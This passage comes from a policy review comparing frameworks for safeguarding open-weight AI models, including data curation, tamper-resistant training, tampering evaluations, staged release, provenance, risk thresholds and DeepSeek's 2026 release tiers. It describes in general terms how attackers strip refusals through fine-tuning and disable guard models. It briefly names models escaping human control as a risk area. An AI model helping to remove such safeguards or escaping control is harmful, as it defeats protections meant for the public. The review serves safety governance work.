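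| Procedural | Full-access audits, documentation, staged deployment, identity checks, withdrawing or replacing a model, not publishing high-risk models | They work only if the developer acts on them |

AISI also rated the techniques, which it says vary in effectiveness, robustness and how much more research they need. It describes the ratings as the best guesses of technical researchers on its safeguards team. The ratings date from summer 2025, before most of the 2026 experiments on filtering and tamper resistance.

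A safeguard's category is a poor guide to its strength. Data curation and tamper-resistant fine-tuning are both model-based, but in biology, data curation has resisted adversarial fine-tuning far better. Model provenance helps people trace a model but doesn't stop it from answering a dangerous question. AISI compares it to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. AISI thinks the main obstacle to wider use is getting distribution platforms to adopt provenance methods.

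AISI's two priorities, data curation and audits with full access, come from different groups. Data curation reduces the risk of publishing a model, and audits measure the remaining risk so that the developer can decide whether to publish. Each is much less useful without the other. A developer that filters its data but never fine-tunes the finished model on hazardous material won't know how quickly an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. An audit of an unfiltered model may only show that the developer shouldn't release it, and by then changing the data would mean training the model again.

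The audits are classed as procedural, although they involve the same adversarial fine-tuning that Casper and colleagues count as technical. Both labels are reasonable, because the test uses machine learning but protects people only if someone gives the auditors access and takes the results seriously.

AISI also lists withholding a high-risk model's weights, which it calls a strong defence against many of the risks. A scheme limited to machine-learning methods leaves this option out. That could mislead readers about the choices available, since a developer that works through all five stages and finds the model still too dangerous can still withhold the weights.

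### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides AI safety research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm wasn't enough.

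The agenda includes safeguards for open weights in more than one of these areas. It lists data curation, tamper-resistant unlearning and tests of maliciously fine-tuned models under "development". It lists model provenance under "resilience", along with other ways to track how AI spreads. Staged release isn't among its priorities for open weights.

The contributors are fairly clear about how strong they think each measure is:

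- **Data curation** is the safeguard they consider hardest to remove after release, although researchers don't yet know which capabilities it works for.
- **Tamper-resistant unlearning** has generally struggled, and they call for better methods.
- **Worst-case tests** are necessary but uncommon, and it's still unclear how to carry them out rigorously.
- **Model provenance** is possible to evade but often informative.

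They conclude that nobody can rely on prevention alone once the weights are public. Much of what they recommend under resilience would therefore work whichever model an attacker used. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests, and software maintainers could fix vulnerabilities faster. Casper and colleagues would not count either as a technical safeguard for open weights, but such measures are still useful if an attacker gets past all of the developer's safeguards.

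The agenda also identifies work that competing companies and countries could share. Filters for weapons protocols and child sexual abuse material are a good candidate, since they are easy to pass on and no developer gains from training on such material. Sharing them would especially help smaller developers, who may not be able to afford their own.

The Singapore agenda is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, a broader review of the evidence chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's 2026 edition groups technical safeguards for AI models in general by whether they act during development, during deployment or afterwards, and it discusses open-weight models separately. It is cautious about how well these safeguards protect open models, which people can modify and run unmonitored.

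These works broadly agree, but they aren't independent. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, who worked on the five-stage classification, were two of the Singapore agenda's three lead writers. The third, Oskar Galeev, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. Bengio co-wrote the five-stage paper and sat on the Singapore steering committee. The agenda had many other contributors, so it reflects more than the view of a small group, but they didn't all agree on how to rank its priorities. The claim in several of these documents that data curation is the strongest safeguard rests largely on the same few experiments.

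### Where a guard model belongs

A guard model does the same thing whichever scheme is used to classify it, but its standing varies a great deal.

| Scheme | Sorts measures by | Place of a guard model | How useful it is thought to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Stage in the model's life | Excluded | Valuable to release with a model, but trivial to disable |
| AISI | Where the safeguard sits | Scaffolding-based | Useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse |
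| François and colleagues | Harm and step in building a product | Filtering | One of the main ways to make a product safer |
| Singapore Consensus | Purpose | Control | Very useful in general, but easy to disable in an open model |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | When the safeguard acts | Deployment | Weaker for open models, where users can remove it |

Casper and colleagues also cite *Open horizons* and Partnership on AI as discussing content moderation tools, so all four earlier overviews cover such filters.

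The schemes give similar accounts of what a guard model can do, but they differ in whose behaviour they treat as most important. A guard model adds almost nothing against a skilled attacker with a copy of the weights, but it could be the most important safeguard a small company has if its chatbot might encourage a vulnerable teenager to self-harm.

François and colleagues are also the only ones in this group to examine the drawbacks of filters in any detail. A guard model slows down replies and needs extra memory, which is a problem on a cheap phone. It also makes mistakes, which can affect some people more than others. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments, gave higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay". Those words had often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. A company choosing a guard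 model needs to know about such errors, but classifying filters only by whether an attacker can remove them gives no reason to look for these errors.

The same classifier can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. François and colleagues distinguish "online" filtering, which happens while people use a product, from "offline" filtering, which a developer can use to clean data before training. Speed matters less offline, so they suggest that a developer might run a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard in its product and a 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma model on its data. In the product, the classifier is an add-on that Casper and colleagues exclude. If the developer uses it to remove hazardous documents before pretraining, it becomes part of data curation, and users who download the finished model have no filter to switch off.

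## How do governance bodies assign safeguards to actors and risk levels?

Governance bodies give developers most of the responsibility for preventing harm, and expect hosting sites and application makers to handle much of the response when harm occurs. They also link how openly a developer may release a model to how dangerous it is. The two schemes written specifically for open-release decisions leave the exact threshold to judgement, so two developers could follow the same scheme and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

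### Four kinds of actor

The person harmed by an open model may be several companies away from the one that trained it. In April 2024, Partnership on AI and the code-hosting company GitHub held a workshop on who along that chain should do what. The resulting scheme, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, came out that July and covers four main actors:

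- **Model providers** train a base model and publish its weights.
- **Model adapters** fine-tune or otherwise modify it.
- **Hosting services** distribute models, and some also run them for users.
- **Application developers** build products on top.

For example, several actors could divide the work of countering sexual images made without the subject's consent. The model provider can screen its training data, and both the provider and anyone who adapts the model can add filters. A hosting service can remove models that people have tailored to make such images. An application developer can add detection and a way for users to report abuse, and social media companies can limit the spread of images that the other safeguards miss.

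Partnership on AI lists 15 measures, of which ten are meant to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. The table shows how many measures each actor has main or secondary responsibility for. Several measures have more than one main actor.

| Actor | Prevent (10) | Detect (2) | Respond (3) | Secondary role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model adapters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
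| Hosting services | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Application developers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Providers are primarily responsible for filtering training data, testing for misuse, building durable safeguards, staging the release and adding fingerprints to the weights. Most of these steps have to happen before anyone else has the model. Providers are also supposed to publish guidance and a licence that forbids harmful uses. Hosting services moderate the models they carry, penalise users who break the rules, and decide with providers when to stop offering a model.

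Partnership on AI gives adapters only one main responsibility, adding safety measures suited to a particular use, and they share it with application developers. But ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and the adapter is often the only company able to test the altered model before customers use it. Partnership on AI makes adapters a secondary actor for safety testing and expects that they may need closer attention from policymakers as the business matures. Given the evidence since then, retesting a model after modifying it should probably be one of their main responsibilities.

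A hosting service that runs models on its own servers can monitor their use much as an application developer can, but a service that only offers downloads can't see what people do with the files. Penalties depend on user accounts, so they affect people who upload harmful models more than people who download them. Partnership on AI also considers having hosts review a model's documentation before accepting it, but warns that this could slow projects that publish frequent updates and might turn the host from a neutral platform into a publisher.

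The division of labour has held up better than some of the technical advice. In 2024, Partnership on AI considered it infeasible to embed a watermark in a language model's weights, but Zhao and colleagues have since done this with little loss of quality. Partnership on AI also called for research on models that break when someone tries to remove their safeguards, but most defences of that kind have done badly when outsiders attacked them for long enough.

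Assigning safeguards to each actor in the chain works best when they all want to behave responsibly. Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use, by people who are careless or uninformed, from deliberate misuse, which may call for wider public-safety measures such as stronger protection against biological threats. Someone who downloads a model, strips its safeguards and runs it at home is the adapter, host and application developer at once. The only remaining protections are then the provider's measures and whatever protects the intended victims.

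### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU attaches legal duties to some of these roles. Its AI Act sets binding obligations for providers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to help companies comply. The Code is voluntary, according to Sidley's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Tse and colleagues list four duties for providers of openly licensed models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections.

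The last duty, securing the weights, protects them from theft only until anyone can download them. That protection matters if the developer is widening access in stages or may decide not to publish at all.

According to Tse and colleagues, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's role when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small company that teaches a model to answer questions about the company's products would presumably not meet this condition, but a laboratory that trains an open model much further and makes it considerably better at hacking might.

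Removing a model's refusals is a harder case. A few dozen training examples can be enough, so the change would hardly ever count as significant if regulators judged it by the amount of training. It could be one of the most significant changes if they judged it by what the model would then do for an attacker. Under either measure, someone who uploads an uncensored version anonymously is unlikely to take up a provider's duties.

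Outside such rules, Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm. A hosting service can delete the file and a provider can withdraw support, but neither necessarily pays for the damage.

### What open-weight developers have to replace

Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, started from a general scheme called the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published it in July 2026, and many of its measures assume that the developer still controls access. For models of intermediate risk, it relies on three in particular:

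- checking who the users are
- restricting what goes into and comes out of the model through an API
- overseeing where and how people deploy the model

Tse and colleagues identify these as the measures that fail when a developer publishes the weights. They instead propose doing some of the work earlier, in pretraining, and assigning some of it to hosting platforms and companies that build on the model. They divide the measures into four stages.

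| Mitigation stage | Main measures | Chief limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-development | Filter hazardous material out of the training data | The model can still use hazardous information supplied later |
| Development | Tamper-resistant training, removable modules, guard models, encryption | Fine-tuning defeats many safeguards, and users can leave out guard models |
| Deployment | Choose a release channel and publish documentation | The developer can't reverse a full release |
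| Post-deployment | Trace models and AI-generated content; monitor use through platforms | People can remove the marks or run a copy privately |

The stages correspond to data curation, training, release and monitoring. The framework treats evaluation separately, as risk analysis, because its results feed into decisions at every stage. Tse and colleagues say this structure follows recent taxonomies from Partnership on AI, AISI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Forum's July 2025 taxonomy is narrower than the other two because it covers only measures against the misuse of AI in biology. All three taxonomies support acting at more than one point in a model's life.

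The scheme moves identity checks and some monitoring to the distribution platforms. But if a platform checked everyone before a download, the release would no longer be fully public, so these checks seem more useful for vetted downloads than for weights that are already public.

The general framework also relies on risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility inside the company. Open-weight developers still need these, but their committees have no authority over anyone outside the company who fine-tunes the model. Tse and colleagues want adapters, hosts and application developers to set up their own committees, boards and lines of responsibility. Their approach is close to Partnership on AI's, but puts more emphasis on each company's internal governance.

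For monitoring, they suggest using indirect evidence. A company that offers a comparable closed model could study abuse on its own API to infer what people may be doing with downloaded models. Researchers could also watch public sites for worrying derivatives, and companies could share early warnings. None of this shows what happens on a private machine, but it might reveal a new kind of misuse before anyone reports a serious incident.

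### Four factors in setting a threshold

Tse and colleagues take two kinds of boundary from the general framework. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. To adapt these boundaries to open weights, they consider four factors:

- **Deployment environment (E)** is the setting in which people use the model, including who the users are and how much oversight there is.
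- **Threat source (T)** is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from a criminal to a faulty connection with another system.
- **Enabling capability (C)** is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible, assuming no additional safeguards.
- **Societal resilience (R)** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. An assessor has to weigh the four factors together rather than apply a formula or test each one separately.

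Suppose a model is good at exploiting a common type of flaw in hospital software. In January, few hospitals have installed the fix, so publishing the weights would be too dangerous. By June, most have installed it, so R has risen and publishing the same weights may be acceptable, even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

The assessment of T has to cover people with a wide range of skills and resources. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can fully retrain it and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. A public release gives all of them the weights at once, and one capable team can remove the safeguards for everyone else. An assessor therefore can't dismiss an attack just because few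 people could carry it out.

Tse and colleagues would judge a model against R, the resilience of "the receiving society", but this is hard to apply because a public download reaches every society at the same time. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, points out that people can run open models in countries that cannot develop such models themselves. A release that a rich country with well-funded cybersecurity agencies can absorb may overwhelm a country without them. A cautious assessor would use the resilience of the more vulnerable countries, but that could postpone many releases for years.

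The framework also treats loss of human control inconsistently. Its red and yellow lines, taken from the general framework, include this risk, but it is missing from the list of risks that open release makes worse. A developer that used only the open-weight version could miss a risk that would still be grounds for suspending a release.

### From risk level to release

The assessment puts a model into one of three zones, each with its own release options. The proposals in CFG's *Beyond the binary*, written in July 2025, match these zones fairly well, though it has no numbered tiers.

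| Zone | Release options in the framework | Closest option in CFG's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up after release | Open access, which CFG expects to suit most models |
| Yellow: tolerable with safeguards | Staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, gated access, or an API while the developer considers publishing | Downloads for credentialed researchers, or a sandbox where people can use the model without the raw weights |
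| Red: unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release | No release |

For models of intermediate risk, CFG borrows an approach from medical research. Scientists who want UK Biobank data, for example, have to apply for it and meet security standards. The same could apply to a model that is scientifically valuable but too dangerous to release to everyone. A sandbox avoids the risk that a recipient leaks the weights, but it also prevents much of the research that needs them. Both controlled access to the weights and sandboxes need money and staff for as long as they operate.

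A model belongs in the green zone only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions that people might make from it, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. Better refusal training therefore can't move a model from yellow to green if attackers can easily undo that training. For instance, two weeks of strengthening GLM-5.3's refusals couldn't have been enough on their own to move it to green.

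Other ways to reach green are more convincing. The developer could withhold a module that contains the dangerous ability, or retrain the model without the hazardous data. Defenders could fix the weaknesses that the model would exploit. Early testing could also show that the developer had overestimated the danger. A yellow-zone stage should ideally give time for one of these to happen.

The red zone is of little use if the developer discovers the danger too late. Tse and colleagues say that the response must then shift to the wider ecosystem, meaning platforms, companies that run the model and the people who defend likely targets. They also recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. For example, a developer shouldn't reuse test results from an API version when it decides to publish the weights.

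China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, has issued a new version of the country's official guidance every year since 2024. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the 2025 version introduced principles for grading risk. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names three dimensions for grading risk: the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. Each grade is supposed to have matching measures.

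TC260's grading is easier to apply to a finished application than to the decision to publish a model. A bank installing a chatbot knows roughly where it will use it and how many customers it has, but a developer publishing weights doesn't know the setting or the number of users, because the same model could end up in a toy or a power station. The grading avoids treating every use of an open model as equally risky, but a developer would have to guess the most dangerous likely use.

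TC260 sees weaknesses in both open and closed models. People can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. A closed model's safeguards follow rules that the company doesn't fully disclose. Outsiders have trouble checking these safeguards, and users can't adjust them to their needs. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) connected the previous version with growing concern in China about the abuse of open models.

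Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell people about the risks and security duties that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. Their text names version 2.0 of TC260's framework but cites version 3.0. Such rules mostly help people who want to comply. The framework also seems to have limited legal force, since Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* described the original 2024 version as non-binding guidance.

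### Who decides how dangerous a model is

Most of these schemes let developers classify their own models, even though developers have an interest in the result. CFG proposes that government safety institutes develop the thresholds and document the tests. The developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim about the model's safety to the evidence for it. An institute could challenge a step in that argument, which is harder to do when a company just announces that a model is safe.

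CFG gives an example of what happens without a shared standard. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher overall than Opus 4 on general benchmarks but came with few restrictions. The comparison is suggestive at best, because general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons. CFG acknowledges that these benchmarks didn't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests.

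Expert assessors may also disagree. CFG compares two American reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies focused on specialised design tools and found that these couldn't yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND, a research organisation, looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. Both concluded that an attacker still needed considerable expertise in biology. But someone who read only the National Academies report might favour continued monitoring, while someone who read only RAND's might want stronger preventive measures.

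To reduce this problem, CFG suggests bringing specialists into the safety institutes permanently. One precedent is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews new chemistry that could affect the treaty. CFG also suggests pairing institutes with national security agencies, so that the institutes can use classified information and publish practical conclusions without the sensitive details. This would probably improve the tests, but outsiders would have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence.

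China's approach combines assessments by the company itself, verification by a third party, and reviews and spot checks by regulators, according to the researcher Li Yangchun in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from Chinese state radio's website, 央广网. Wang Zhiwei, an official in the same report, says that China still needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety filters. Checking whether a company carried out a test is of limited use if nobody has developed a good one.

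### How much technical guidance they give

Casper and colleagues' five stages help separate practical guidance from general duties. In the table, "detail" means a scheme describes particular methods or their limits, and "duty" means it mainly assigns someone the task.

| Stage | Partnership on AI | Tse and colleagues | CFG | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Detail, mostly on child sexual abuse material | Detail | Omitted | Lists false, biased and poisoned data as risks |
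| Training | Duty, with a call for research | Detail | Some detail | Warns that people can remove safeguards |
| Evaluation | Some detail | Detail | Duty | Duty |
| Release | Duty | Detail | Detail | Duty |
| Monitoring | Duty, with some detail on fingerprints | Detail | Duty | Duty |

Only Tse and colleagues give detail at all five stages. They had the advantage of writing last, after most of the experiments on filtering and tampering. They explain, for example, that an evaluation has to include fine-tuning, model editing, pruning and merging. But they don't tell developers how accurate a data filter needs to be, or how many fine-tuning steps a test should include.

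Partnership on AI gives its most practical advice on child sexual abuse material. A provider can compare training images with databases of known material, report any matches, and keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content to prevent an image generator from learning to combine the two. Partnership on AI otherwise concentrates on hateful, explicit, private or copyrighted content, and doesn't discuss filtering out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. It also suggests testing the base model by fine-tuning it to behave as badly as possible.

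The most surprising gap is that CFG's proposal leaves out data curation. Its technical section instead describes TAR, weight encryption and unlearning as promising but immature. CFG published the proposal in July 2025, shortly before *Deep Ignorance* presented the strongest evidence for filtering. Qi and colleagues had already shown that attackers could easily defeat TAR. A reader who followed CFG's technical advice today would put too much effort into changing finished models.

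The schemes also disagree about whether developers should publish their training data. Partnership on AI thinks developers should consider it, since outsiders could then check how the data was collected and filtered. CFG warns that releasing data along with the weights could make it easier to retrain a model for harm. For a model trained on filtered data, developers could compromise by publishing the data that remained after filtering, giving auditors private access to the hazardous data they removed, and describing the filter in enough detail for others to judge it.

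### Should open models have lower thresholds?

There is disagreement over whether an open model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Tse and colleagues argue that it should, because a closed developer's controls reduce some of the risk, whereas open weights let more people attack the model in more settings, with no way to recall it. Partnership on AI cites a similar recommendation to hold open models to a "higher bar" when evaluating the risk of abuse.

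CFG would allow open release only if the developer provides credible evidence that safeguards can control the risks. It accepts that some future models may never qualify, which could leave most of the world without access to them. CFG also worries about closed models facing strict scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. This concern supports testing both properly, but doesn't by itself require a lower threshold for either.

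Some arguments favour open models. Partnership on AI wants assessments to include how open models might improve defences, because these improvements could outweigh the risks in some areas. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that closed models are less secure than a simple comparison with open models suggests, since customers can sometimes override safeguards through hosted fine-tuning. They think outside researchers may find threats that a company's own staff would miss, which could allow developers to raise the thresholds for open models over time.

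Outside scrutiny is a weaker reason to relax the threshold for the model already released, because attackers can keep the faulty version. It better supports relaxing the threshold for a later model, once people have shown that they can find problems and defend against them quickly enough.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose we score how much a model helps an attacker from 0 to 100, and 60 is dangerous. A model scores 45 with its refusals in place and 70 without them. If it stays behind an API with strong safeguards, attackers may get little more than 45, so the developer can reasonably offer it. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the refusals and get help at the 70 level.

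A tester could account for the loss of safeguards either by testing the model as released and lowering the threshold for open models, perhaps to 40, or by removing the refusals before testing and keeping the threshold at 60. Both methods rule out publishing this model. But applying the lower threshold to the version without refusals would count the loss of safeguards twice. It would block a model that scored 50 after tampering, even though the help attackers could get from it is below the dangerous level.

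Tse and colleagues argue for a lower threshold, applied to the model as released. OpenAI instead tested gpt-oss under worst-case conditions and used the same High level it applies to closed models. The two approaches are more compatible than they seem in the argument about thresholds.

Some extra margin seems justified even after a worst-case test, because a better attack may appear later and people may combine the model with new tools. In the example, a developer might set the limit for the tampered model at 55 instead of 60. The right margin is probably larger for biology than for hacking, since defences against biological threats improve more slowly.

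## What do open-weight developers report doing?

In 2025, most leading open-weight developers reported some filtering of their training data but almost no safeguards at the other four stages. Some of the main releases of 2026 came with more safeguards, including delays before the weights were released and tests of model versions that no longer refused requests. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on when it would withhold a model's weights, but the policy disappeared from its website the next day.

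### What developers disclosed up to 2025

Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models for mentions of safeguards. To choose the language models, they ranked organisations that had released a foundation model in 2025 by total downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October that year. They picked the most downloaded model from each of the top ten, treating a family with shared documentation as one model. They also chose a group of image and video generators that other researchers had identified as common tools for making deepfakes.

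For each model, they recorded how much the documentation said about each of the five stages. The table counts the ten language models.

| Stage | Dedicated section or paper | Paragraph | One to three sentences | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
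| Model provenance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

IBM gave data curation a dedicated section in its report on Granite 3.3. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph about it for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4, and Alibaba and Google wrote a few sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. There is no mention of it in the documentation for DeepSeek-R1, Z.AI's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE-Deep or Llada-8B. Of these developers, only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation, which it ran on gpt-oss.

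Developers of image and video generators reported even less. The documentation for two generators, FLUX and Wan2.x, included one to three sentences on filtering data for safety, and none of the generators' documentation covered any other stage. (Casper and colleagues count five generators in their text but list six in their table, which adds Stable Video Diffusion.) Filtering out sexual abuse material is supposed to be standard practice for such models, so some of these developers either didn't do it or didn't document it.

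Even the figure of six in ten for data curation probably overstates how many developers used the kind of filtering that worked in *Deep Ignorance*. Some of the six described safety data for later phases of training, not the removal of hazardous text before pretraining. The survey also measured only how much each developer wrote, so a dedicated section could describe a poor filter, and Casper and colleagues say their table isn't a scorecard.

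Developers may also have used safeguards that the survey does not record. For example, it found no mention of staged release for Stable Diffusion, although Stability AI offered the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA had also published guard models, which the survey did not cover.

The models were chosen by popularity rather than capability, so some omissions are more worrying than others. Llada-8B has only 8 billion parameters, so the lack of a tampering test probably matters little. The same omission is harder to excuse for DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out.

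Casper and colleagues offer three explanations for the gaps: developers don't use the methods, they use them without reporting it, or effective methods don't exist yet. The right explanation probably differs by stage. A lack of effective methods could explain why developers don't report tamper-resistant training, since outside testers have broken nearly every such defence. It is a poor reason to skip tampering tests or staged release, because a simple tampering test needs only a few steps of fine-tuning and staged release needs no new technique.

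### What changed with the 2026 releases

The clearest change in 2026 was in evaluation. Casper and colleagues had known of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported a fine-tuning study of Inkling. NVIDIA, which also offers Inkling, says the pre-release tests included "refusal-suppressed variants", which are versions altered to refuse less. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test V4 Pro with and without filters. Paskov and colleagues' review of releases up to April 2026 suggests that these developers were still unusual.

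Several developers also delayed releasing their weights, though not always for safety. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own apps and API in mid-July and promised the weights by 27 July. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) explains that the company was settling technical details with open-source maintainers and the companies that would run the model. Moonshot didn't present the delay as a safety measure, though a delay like this could still reveal a fault.

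Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July and held back Inkling-Small until it had finished testing the smaller model, which it released on 30 July (Thinking Machines, *Inkling-Small Model Card*, 2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters and Inkling-Small has 276 billion (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in the opposite order, with the smaller models first. Because the larger Inkling model was already public, the delay probably did little to limit misuse, but it gave the company time to find faults specific to the smaller one.

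Developers remained vague about their training data. According to NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, Moonshot's model card doesn't disclose the pretraining datasets or how the company collected and labelled them. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he expected from American labs, and its training-data documentation even shorter, with almost nothing of interest. Outsiders can't judge what a filter removed without knowing what the original data contained.

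Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This kind of training is hard to detect by comparing models' weights, and a statement from the developer is a much easier and more reliable way to learn about it. A developer that trains on another model's output also has to check that output, so filtering web text is not enough.

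Alibaba and Tencent announced that they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models before releasing the weights, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The article doesn't describe their methods, so it isn't clear whether the abilities would be missing from the weights or only blocked by refusals.

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

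On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It reaffirmed the company's commitment to open weights and set conditions for releasing its most capable models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four areas of risk, which 观察者网 describes in more detail:

- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
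- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or influence important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** whether it could drift from its intended goals and escape human control.

DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its hosted service (its website and API), and ChinaTechNews reports that each needs its own approval. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek has to test the model in all four areas without the filters that protect the hosted service.

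According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek considers inclination because a model that is able to deceive people but not inclined to do so is a different case from one that is both.

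That distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose inclinations stay as the developer left them. It's less reassuring for published weights, because fine-tuning can cheaply change a model's inclinations. Testing without filters is also a weaker check than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Press accounts report that DeepSeek's rule covers filters on the service, but they don't mention fine-tuning the model or removing its refusals.

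### How the three tiers work

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models available at the time, then places it in one of three tiers. It does this separately for each area of risk, because a model with mediocre general scores could still be among the best at hacking.

| Tier | Ability in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
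|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analyse the model against red lines, apply safeguards, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

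Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new model that scores 45 is in L1, one that scores 60 is in L2 and one that scores 80 is in L3. Even if the model that scores 60 is in L1 for the other three areas, DeepSeek must take the extra steps before publishing its weights.

程 reports that at L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prioritise safeguards that still work after release. This would favour filtering the training data over adding a guard model. DeepSeek also has to record how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much risk the release adds, both on its own and cumulatively. Recording the cumulative effect is a sensible response to many small increases in risk, though it won't prevent them unless someone acts on the record.

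The red lines come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, the general scheme that Tse and colleagues adapted for open weights. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. Outsiders would therefore know that the company had found the margin sufficient, but not how large it was.

DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, so readers should at least get a summary of its risk assessment. 程 reports that the company will use the card to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the areas of risk it covered, and give the main results and the reasons for release. If DeepSeek does this for each model, readers will be able to tell a missing assessment from an unreported one, which Casper and colleagues could not do.

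When the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). After a release, it plans to accept feedback and follow public reports and research about the model.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the people who test a model to be independent of those who manage its release. This should make it easier for testers to report bad news, but the people who make the final decision still work for the company and may want to release the model.

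### How recent models would have fared

The choice of comparison matters a lot for DeepSeek's own models. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the September model of that name as the best open model on cybersecurity tasks, ahead of Kimi K3 but behind the leading closed models. By that description, the model would have been in L2 for cyberattacks and needed the committee's approval.

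But Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws. If DeepSeek had used GLM-5.3 as the reference, V4.1-Flash might have been in L1. A developer could avoid the extra steps, even unintentionally, by choosing a favourable reference model or test.

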